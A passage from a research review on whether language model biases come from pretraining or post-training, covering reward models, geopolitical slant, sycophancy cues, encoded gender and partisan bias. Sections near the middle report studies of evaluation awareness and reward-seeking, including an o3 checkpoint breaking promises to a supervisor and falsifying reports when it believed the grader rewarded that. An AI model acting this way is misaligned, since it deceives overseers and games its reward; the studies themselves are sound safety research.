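where $p$ is the token's probability under a Gemma model and $q$ its probability under a Llama model. According to the formula for the optimum of preference optimisation, the difference in logarithms is proportional to the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. Multiplying by the average probability prevents tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion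 parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How much preference data narrows the gap

The ten public reward models differ in their training as well as their base models, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed during the first third of training as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". The remaining gap then stayed stable.

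More data reduced the difference in tests on subsets of a larger dataset, which ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That number may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at the largest data size. Two public models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, also still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

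Two developers could use identical human judgements and still train their assistants with different rewards, because each reward model's own biases influence the rewards that the judgements leave undetermined. Even small differences in reward can matter when the penalty is weak.

If the assistant and the reward model come from the same base model, the base model's values can enter the assistant twice, through the reference model and through the reward. Developers have a reason to accept this shared bias, because choosing an unrelated reward model could make the assistant less capable. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes PPO training of a Tülu 3 assistant with 17 reward models. Performance fell significantly when the reward model started from a different post-trained model, even though some of these reward models had excellent benchmark scores.

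Nobody has yet measured how much of the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" carries over to an assistant. The researchers scored short answers but did not train an assistant with their reward models. Raters may also express clear preferences about realistic conversations that they would not express about single words, which would reduce the influence of any leaning inherited from the base model.

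### Deployed frontier models

Neither the cross-tuning study nor the reward-model study shows what happens in the most capable deployed assistants. Itzhak and colleagues tested models with at most 11 billion parameters after SFT alone. Of the ten public reward models, seven had 8 billion parameters or fewer and three had 27 billion, and the study did not examine any commercial assistant's reward model. At companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, longer post-training and automatically checked rewards could reduce the base model's influence on some traits but not others. Swapping post-training data between two of these companies' base models would test this directly, but outsiders don't have the weights or the data.

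The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which applied Gemini's SFT data to a version of the model that had only been pretrained. Most of the safety-related properties the team examined seemed to come from pretraining and SFT combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and does not extend the finding to other model families. Separating the influence of Gemini's pretraining from that of its SFT data would require fine-tuning the same base model on another developer's examples.

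## Which biases does post-training itself create or strengthen?

Swapping post-training data shows whether a difference between assistants comes from the base model or the training examples, but it can miss a bias that post-training gives to all of them. To look for such a bias, researchers compare an assistant with its own base model or follow one model through successive stages of training. Several of these comparisons have found traits that the assistant showed strongly but the base model hardly showed. It is harder to tell whether post-training created these traits or only made them visible.

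### Geopolitical preferences

Bladon and Bent compared seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four pairs come from Chinese developers, two from American ones and one from Mistral, a French company. The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries and filled them in with 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

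The model answers by choosing A or B. Its score is the log-odds of the two letters, $\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})$, averaged over both orders of the countries and signed so that positive values favour China. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

A model biased toward China should name China when asked which country acted more justifiably and the other country when asked which acted less justifiably, while a model biased toward a particular word would give the same answer both times. Bladon and Bent therefore based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the answers reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations. With a threshold of 50%, 75 scenarios qualified and the effects kept the same direction.

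These are the scores of the four Chinese pairs with English prompts:

| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. Baichuan and GLM also moved towards China but ended close to neutral, and Yi moved slightly away. The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. If a Western model's move against China counts as a shift towards its developer's own region, six of the seven families shifted that way.

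Six of seven families moving in the expected direction is weak evidence for a general rule. If each family's direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur 12.5% of the time ($p = 0.125$). A test that also uses the sizes of the shifts gives $p = 0.032$, but two of the seven families are hard to interpret. GLM's base model had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and post-training reduced them. The researchers suspect that the released "base" version had already been trained on instruction data. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B only 0.04% of its probability, and its assistant gave them 9% in English, so their scores describe a small part of what the models would have written. Without these two families, four of the remaining five moved in the expected direction, and coin tosses would produce a split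 at least that lopsided 37.5% of the time.

"Towards the developer's region" is also a loose description of the Western results, because the main score measures only attitudes to China. Mistral's assistant was biased against France in English (−1.46) and in favour of it only in French (+0.45), so post-training did not produce a consistent preference for the developer's country in this model.

The evidence is much stronger for Qwen alone. Its base model answered with A or B almost every time, so its neutral score does not come from a failure to answer. The shift hardly changed when the researchers gave both versions the same introductory sentence. The assistant even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. A system prompt asking for neutrality reduced its preference by about 56% when it was asked who acted more justifiably, and by about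 36% when it was asked who acted less justifiably.

But the preference also shrank when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. Its log-odds at the moment of choosing fell to +0.84, and its final choices favoured China barely more often than the other country. A forced choice between two letters may therefore exaggerate the slant users would see in ordinary conversation. However, the scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects where a Chinese developer's preferences might be strongest.

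Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may hold preferences that their test misses. They also can't tell which part of post-training changed Qwen's preferences, or whether Alibaba intended the change. Training for helpfulness or for caution on sensitive subjects could change a model's attitude to countries as a side effect.

### Misleading cues

Research on misleading cues comes closer to separating new traits from old ones because it examines activations as well as answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* studied seven kinds of cue in five model families. These included a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, and a fake earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen a wrong option. The study counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the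 suggested wrong option with it.

| Family | Flips by the base model | Flips by the assistant (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

In four families, the base model almost never followed the cue. Qwen's base model followed it more often than its assistant did, possibly because earlier assistants had helped prepare its pretraining data.

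Raw counts of flips can be misleading, since a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to abandon. As a share of the questions OLMo 2 had answered correctly without the cue, flips rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. SFT therefore had a large effect before any preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, although this is one model and other developers' training may differ.

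To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers computed a direction for each cue:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flip}} - \mu_{\text{resist}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{flip}}$ is the average activation vector on prompts where the model gave in, and $\mu_{\text{resist}}$ is the average where it kept the right answer. They then tested how well the direction separated the two kinds of prompt in a dataset they had not used to compute it. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen case of resistance. Chance is 0.5, and the assistants averaged between 0.69 and 0.82. Subtracting the direction from an assistant's activations restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flips, compared with less than 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore affects the answer but accounts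 for only part of the behaviour.

Most base models flip too rarely to provide such averages, so the researchers used the assistants' labels instead. They gave each base model the prompts on which its assistant had flipped or resisted, and tested whether the base model's activations also separated the two groups. Because some separation could come from assistants flipping on harder questions, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. In the four families other than Qwen, the remaining signal was 0.01 to 0.09. The assistants' signals were 0.20 to 0.31 above chance.

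The researchers conclude that post-training amplifies the direction three- to fivefold. That multiple is rough, because they compared the assistants with chance but subtracted the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. The direction also differs between a base model and its assistant, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 would mean the two were identical.

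Post-training doesn't seem to have created the trait from nothing, because the base models contain a faint signal of it. The assistants don't seem to have simply inherited it either, since their base models would then follow cues too and the two directions would be similar. The signal in the base models comes mostly from one cue, the user's explicit suggestion, for which it was 0.17. It averaged 0.03 for the other cues tested. Pretraining may teach a model to detect that somebody has proposed an answer, and post-training may then give such information much more influence over what the model writes.

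This would make the bias a side effect of a skill that developers want, because training an assistant to use what the user tells it could also make it rely on remarks it should ignore. But the assistants had not learned a single general habit of following the context. In the two model families tested, a direction computed from the other cues always predicted a cue's flips less well than that cue's own direction. All these results come from models that had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. In a pilot with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and largely different.

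### Scores that cluster around one number

A base model can also look unbiased because it does the task badly. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and assistants from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families grade text, such as a translation, on a scale from 0 to 9. The base models spread their scores widely, while the assistants gave many translations about an 8, regardless of quality.

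Kurtosis measures this. It is 0 for a bell curve and rises when scores pile up around one value. For English-to-German translations, human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. The kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 in the base model to 128.17 in the assistant, and Qwen's rose from 0.53 to 21.05.

Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment induces the bias, but their results vary by task, model and language. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction, but in only 15 of the 28 on translation. In translation, it rose for all seven language pairs with Gemma but for only one with Qwen. For translations from Nepali and Sinhala, it fell or stayed nearly level in three of the four models, possibly because post-training data contains little text in these languages.

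Sato and colleagues suggest that the base models' scores varied because these models followed the instructions so poorly that they gave almost random numbers. For most language pairs, the assistants' scores agreed more closely with human ratings than the base models' scores did, even though post-training had in many cases also led the assistants to favour a particular score. Gemma was an exception in English to German, where its correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08 after post-training.

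This could affect later training when developers use such models as judges. If a judge gives two answers the same score, the formula for preference optimisation implies that the trained model keeps the reference model's preference between them.

### Changes from one stage to the next

Comparing only a base model and a finished assistant can hide changes in opposite directions. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle et al., 2024), an early study of how training stages interact, examined bias against transgender and nonbinary people in 12 models at different stages of DPO. Common bias tests miss these harms because they compare only men and women. The researchers found that DPO could amplify stigmatising language and language that denies a person's gender identity, both already present in the base models. The outcome depended heavily on the preceding SFT.

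Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from every training stage, so researchers can study the stages separately. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter assistant became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO without running it. They took the difference between the model's activations on the two responses in each preference pair, then projected it onto a vector for each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. The changes during DPO therefore came largely from patterns in the preference data that a developer could have detected in advance.

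Awareness of being tested follows a similar path. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Models that write this tend to look safer than they are. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. SFT raised it substantially, DPO lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again.

The rate may be low in pretraining partly because base models seldom comment on the prompts they receive. But this cannot explain why the rate roughly doubled from Olmo 3 32B Think to Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The two share the same base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, and differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

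### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might also make a model more inclined to do whatever gets a high score from its grader, the program or model that evaluates its answers. Researchers call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to do what the developer intends, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

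Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned a model on invented news articles, memos and textbooks according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Their measure is

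$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ does not, and the second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the reverse. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to include both preferences. In preliminary experiments with only one, models inferred that the other parties probably wanted the same thing, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please the user. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may recognise a prompt about graders as a test.

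*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, none of which had safety training. It used 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations but smaller and less certain on the other two.

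The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
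|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and increased by a factor of about 68 at the late one. With this belief, the late model broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended on believing that honesty would earn reward. The checkpoints differed in the same way on a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

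To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a particular party. The measure usually identified that party, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. It favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 with weaker training of the same kind changed much less.

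The researchers examined whether later checkpoints are only better at absorbing the documents, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, and found that neither explanation accounts for the trend. But their earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the study shows that the trait grew, but not how much of it came from pretraining. It also does not establish how much reward-seeking remained in the released o3, which did receive safety training.

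The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo runs used different models and training tasks, so we cannot tell from their conflicting results what makes the trait grow.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

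Reinforcement learning on more varied tasks may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a mathematical toy model.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on this task can earn reward on every attempt, so the model has little to gain from thinking about the grader. If the developer spreads the 10,000 attempts evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward at most ten times, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all 10,000 attempts.

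In the toy model, the less likely a model is to reason about reward before training, the more varied the training has to be for such reasoning to take over. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity. Starting with a base model that seldom reasons about reward therefore makes the trait harder to produce but does not rule it out. If real training behaves similarly, cleaning the pretraining data would give less protection as developers add new kinds of task.

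Explanations of why traits spread during reinforcement learning are still mostly qualitative. To make them testable, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

### Why other biases still follow the base model

These findings seem to conflict with the cross-tuning experiment of Itzhak and colleagues, in which cognitive biases mostly followed the base model. This may be partly because the studies measured different traits. Post-training directly teaches a model how to treat a user's claims or how to earn reward, but probably very little of it bears on anchoring.

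The experiments also measure a bias's origin in different ways. A cross-tuning experiment compares assistants with one another, while Bladon and Bent compare each assistant with its own base model. By these measures, the same bias can come from both pretraining and post-training. Belief bias, for example, appeared only after post-training, but its direction depended on the base model.

Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern even when the base models differ only slightly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* argues that the alignment-related properties a model has before heavy reinforcement learning influence what that training does to it. It describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which a behaviour that is more common at the start appears in more of the model's attempts, so it has more opportunities to earn reward and become more common still. Two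 developers using the same tasks and rewards could then see different traits grow, and each would find almost no sign of its trait in the base model.

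## Does alignment remove a bias inside the model or only from its answers?

Studies that look inside models usually find that much of an association remains after post-training has made the answers fairer. But a model has to encode information about gender, race and politics to understand ordinary text, so finding this information in an assistant does not prove that the assistant is biased.

### Political neutrality in Llama 3.1

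Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The comparison relies on a partisan direction, which Tam found by training probes on the assistant's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The partisan score of any text is

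$$s = h \cdot \hat\omega$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at that layer and $\hat\omega$ is the direction the probe learned. A positive score means that the activations resemble those for Republican tweets.

Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences. Many concerned politics, history or science, but some were harmless, such as "The best way to cook a steak is".

| | Base model | Assistant |
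|---|---|---|
| Lowest partisan score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest partisan score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Range | 1.753 | about 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Sparse autoencoder features active on any prompt | 706 | 244 |

The answers became more balanced too. When the prompt began "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the assistant called the organization conservative and listed its positions.

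The drop in range depends heavily on that one prompt, which scored almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. The standard deviation, a steadier measure, fell by a factor of about three.

A more serious difficulty is that the probe was trained on the assistant's activations. Tam therefore warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan lean, which only a probe trained on the base model's own activations could measure. The scores show only that the base model varies more along a direction that separates the parties in the assistant. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the assistant's activations, so the feature counts have the same weakness. If the assistant received its prompts in the usual conversation format, the identical markers around each prompt would also make its activations more alike, whatever the subject.

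Five of the autoencoder's features responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy on abortion and guns. None of the five was active in the assistant on any of the 84 prompts, but they were rarely active in the base model either. In the base model, the feature for attacks on Biden was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and the feature for abortion and guns was active on six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

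To test whether such features affect the text, Tam added their directions to the activations at layer 18 while the models wrote. When Tam added the anti-Biden direction, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant still explained their aims. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but cut its causal connection to the output.

This conclusion rests partly on the finding that steering shifted the partisan score by the same amount in both models. The equal shift is not evidence that the structure survived, because adding a fixed vector to $h$ changes $h \cdot \hat\omega$ by the same amount in any model.

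Some of the connection to the output also remains. In earlier work on the same assistant, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam pushed the activations along the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature, and some answers switched political sides. A push to the left made the assistant complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal insurance, and a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". Individual policy features may have lost their influence on the answers even though the combined direction still has some. Tam's explanation is that the assistant's neutrality is functional, not structural. Both studies cover only this assistant, and comparing it with its base model cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of the rest of Meta's post-training.

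### Gender associations before and after debiasing

Earlier research found only weak or inconsistent correlations between encoded and expressed bias, possibly because it measured the two with different prompts. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) used the same neutral prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse", to measure both.

To measure expressed bias, they had the model write 60 continuations for each profession, and a larger model classified the person described as female, male or neutral. The score for a profession is

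$$b = \frac{F - M}{F + M + N}$$

where $F$, $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of female, male and neutral descriptions. To measure encoded bias, they computed a gender direction from pairs of words such as "woman" and "man", then projected the model's activations for the same prompts onto it. They also ran both measures on months, languages, diseases and colours, which showed little gender pattern.

The researchers then fine-tuned three assistants on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. Out of 60 descriptions, men outnumbered women by 54 before the fine-tuning and by about ten after it.

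The encoded associations changed less. The professions moved somewhat closer together along the gender direction, but they kept much the same order and remained further apart than along almost all of 200 random directions. Fine-tuning reduced the encoded bias a little, so the study's title slightly overstates the result.

To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers deleted it by replacing every activation vector $h$ with

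$$\tilde h = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $v$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. They measured the effect on polarisation, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how widely the professions' bias scores vary around their average. Before debiasing, deleting the direction reduced polarisation from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning brought it. The original assistant had therefore been using this direction, or something closely tied to it, when it chose a gender.

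Adversarial prompting brought the stereotypes back in the fine-tuned assistant, and deleting the direction then reduced polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11. This is good evidence that the old associations were still usable. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the prompt was a request for stereotyped descriptions, which even an unbiased model can produce if it has learned what people used to believe about nurses.

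The results on ordinary writing tasks are more troubling. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading exercises for learners of English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. The fine-tuning data came from existing bias datasets, many of them short and structured, so it may not have included anything like a story. Stories may also make gender harder to avoid. A story about a nurse usually needs "he" or "she", whereas a sentence about a friend who is a nurse can easily avoid a pronoun, and the score treats all-neutral descriptions as unbiased.

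The experiment started from models already trained as assistants and trained only small added matrices, so it does not show how a developer's full post-training affects a base model's associations. Still, a developer who relied on the structured test would have overestimated how much the training corrected the bias.

### When alignment does change the representation

Post-training clearly alters what a model encodes in some cases, sometimes for the worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or colour. Their explicit prompts asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, black is related to a revolver and white to a wallet. Their implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements and would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

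| Biased responses, Llama 3 70B | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

To explain the difference, the researchers took the 8-billion-parameter versions and copied their activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new question, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. They scored the result as the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". The assistant scored 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 they got when the prompt stated that the words were colours. The base model scored −0.022, so both meanings were about equally present. In a second test, the models described their own activations in words, and the assistant gave 74.4% fewer race-related readings than the base model.

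Sun and colleagues propose that safety training takes effect only when the model represents the subject as race. If so, strengthening the model's representation of race should reduce the bias, and it did. When they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms brought the figure down to 42.4%. Trying to remove bias by erasing race from the activations could therefore make this problem worse.

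It is disputable whether the pairings show racial bias. If the assistant interprets "black" as a colour, it may link the word with guilt because of the colour's symbolism in English. Sun and colleagues count as biased any pairing that someone could plausibly take as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model chose the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance. The smaller assistant they examined gave biased responses to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it did not show the contrast between explicit fairness and implicit bias that they wanted to explain.

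*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering appears to lower implicit social bias in some model families but leaves other word associations intact. One possible explanation is that the model starts from the stereotype and suppresses it before giving a final answer.

How alignment affects the representations also depends on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each method, it tests whether a probe can distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones by the difference between their activations.

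| Method | What the model learns from | How well the probe separated responses |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Better |
| GRPO | Scores compared within a group of answers | Better |
| PPO | Scores from a reward model | About the same |
| SimPO | Preference pairs, without a reference model | About the same |
| DPO | Preference pairs, with a reference model | Worse in two of three models |
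| ORPO | Preference pairs combined with SFT | Worse in two of three models |

DPO and ORPO seem to have reduced separability in different ways: DPO rotated features that the model already had, while ORPO weakened them.

These results make it unlikely that alignment does the same thing inside every model, but they provide little evidence about social bias. The probe measured whether a response was of the preferred kind, the starting models had already been through instruction training, and there was no causal test. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that post-training can also strengthen a representation considerably, in this case the direction behind a model's tendency to follow misleading cues.

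### Why encoding is not the same as bias

A model needs to encode gender to work out whom "she" refers to, and political party to summarise an election. Even the association between electricians and men partly reflects who does the job. It becomes a bias when the model uses it where it should not, for example to judge a female electrician's job application.

A probe shows that information is available in a model, but the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, its hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, which are the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. The output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit would recover the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but deleting that unit would not change the output.

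Trained networks also keep information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and they did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretraining. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 75% to 84% when the models started from pretrained word vectors, but 60% to 63% when they started from random ones. These were small networks of an older type, but an assistant could likewise carry associations from pretraining that its answers no longer depend on.

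A probe can also pick up something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that picks up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Tam's partisan score has a similar problem. The assistant's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of the score was a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the rest came from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, a style that was more common in the Republican tweets. The score is therefore not good evidence that the assistant holds conservative opinions.

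A model may even encode the opposite association from the one in its answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Most of the models gave neutral descriptions. When the researchers made them guess, they called babysitters male in 72% to 97% of the pictures, although the activations often leaned towards female words. Weakening the female association would not have corrected these answers.

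### From information to decisions

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, define a model as biased when an irrelevant attribute such as gender or race affects its internal estimate of a person's ability, so not all encoded information counts as bias. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activations for novices' statements from those for experts' statements. Then they changed only the description of the user in otherwise identical questions.

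Some irrelevant attributes did shift the estimate. For instance, Gemma 2 2B gave higher expertise scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender but did change with income.

The expertise direction also affects decisions. When Gemma 2 2B assessed 111 résumés for an IT job, a push towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and a push away lowered it to 25%. This test doesn't show whether a user's race or gender shifts the model's estimate of expertise enough to matter, but the stable reading levels suggest that it often does not.

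*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports the same gap in mortgage decisions. Gemma 3 12B judged 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. It approved both groups at equal rates, but the average difference between the activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. Adding this difference to the activations at sensitive layers reversed nearly all of the decisions in some conditions. In Gemma, moving White applicants' activations towards those of Black applicants changed far more decisions than the reverse, while Qwen 2.5 showed the opposite pattern.

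Comparisons between applicants of the same race indicate that the signal does not come only from using different names. But the researchers multiplied the difference by 5 to 40 before adding it, and adding it without scaling left approval rates equal. The experiment therefore shows a way race could affect decisions, and perhaps a vulnerability to adversarial prompts, but it does not show discrimination in the normal use they tested.

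### What would count as removal

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of whether a model uses some information, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out its four conditions. The model must contain the information, and deleting it must make the model worse at its task. Deleting the same amount of random information must do less damage, and restoring the deleted information must restore performance. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) adds that the task should be impossible without the information.

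*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways deletion can fail. The model may still be able to recover the information, or the deletion may damage related properties. When Tam deleted the partisan direction from Llama's activations, some answers still leaned to one side. After the deletion, the assistant completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". The lean may be encoded in more than one direction, later layers may rebuild it, or it may be distributed throughout the weights.

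Convincing evidence that alignment had removed the link between electricians and men would need to cover four things:

- **Answers:** The assistant shows no preference in stories, decisions and other tasks that do not resemble a bias test.
- **Associations:** New probes, trained on the aligned model at every layer, find no more gender pattern among professions than among months or diseases.
- **Use:** Deleting any gender information that remains at the word "electrician" does not change the gender the model chooses.
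- **Understanding:** The model still knows whom "she" refers to, and its general abilities have not declined.

The last condition is necessary because damage to a model can look like removal of its bias. In the six-method comparison, the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO, so a weaker probe result for that model may reflect damage.

None of these studies meets all four conditions. Bouchouchi and colleagues' debiased assistant fails on stories and still encodes the association. Tam's study has no partisan probe for the base model, and its assistant still responds to the full direction. But neither study shows that removal is impossible, since Bouchouchi and colleagues tried only one fairly narrow kind of training and Tam examined only one finished product.

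Complete removal may not be desirable either. A model that can report that most electricians are men has to store that fact somewhere, and a probe may find it. For many purposes, it would be enough for the model to keep the fact but never use it to choose a pronoun or judge an applicant. That is harder to verify than removal because it has to hold in untested situations and survive any further training.

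## Do suppressed behaviours return when training continues?

Developers often keep training a model after aligning it, to add skills or adapt it to a particular job, and anyone who downloads open weights can do the same. Durability is how well a behavioural change survives this training. Durability matters especially if alignment leaves a bias encoded in the model, because later training might bring the bias back into its answers. In experiments, some suppressed behaviours returned quickly and others hardly returned at all, depending on the behaviour, the new training data and the method of suppression.

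### Why a small dataset might lose to a large one

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known theory that traces fragile alignment to pretraining. It won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

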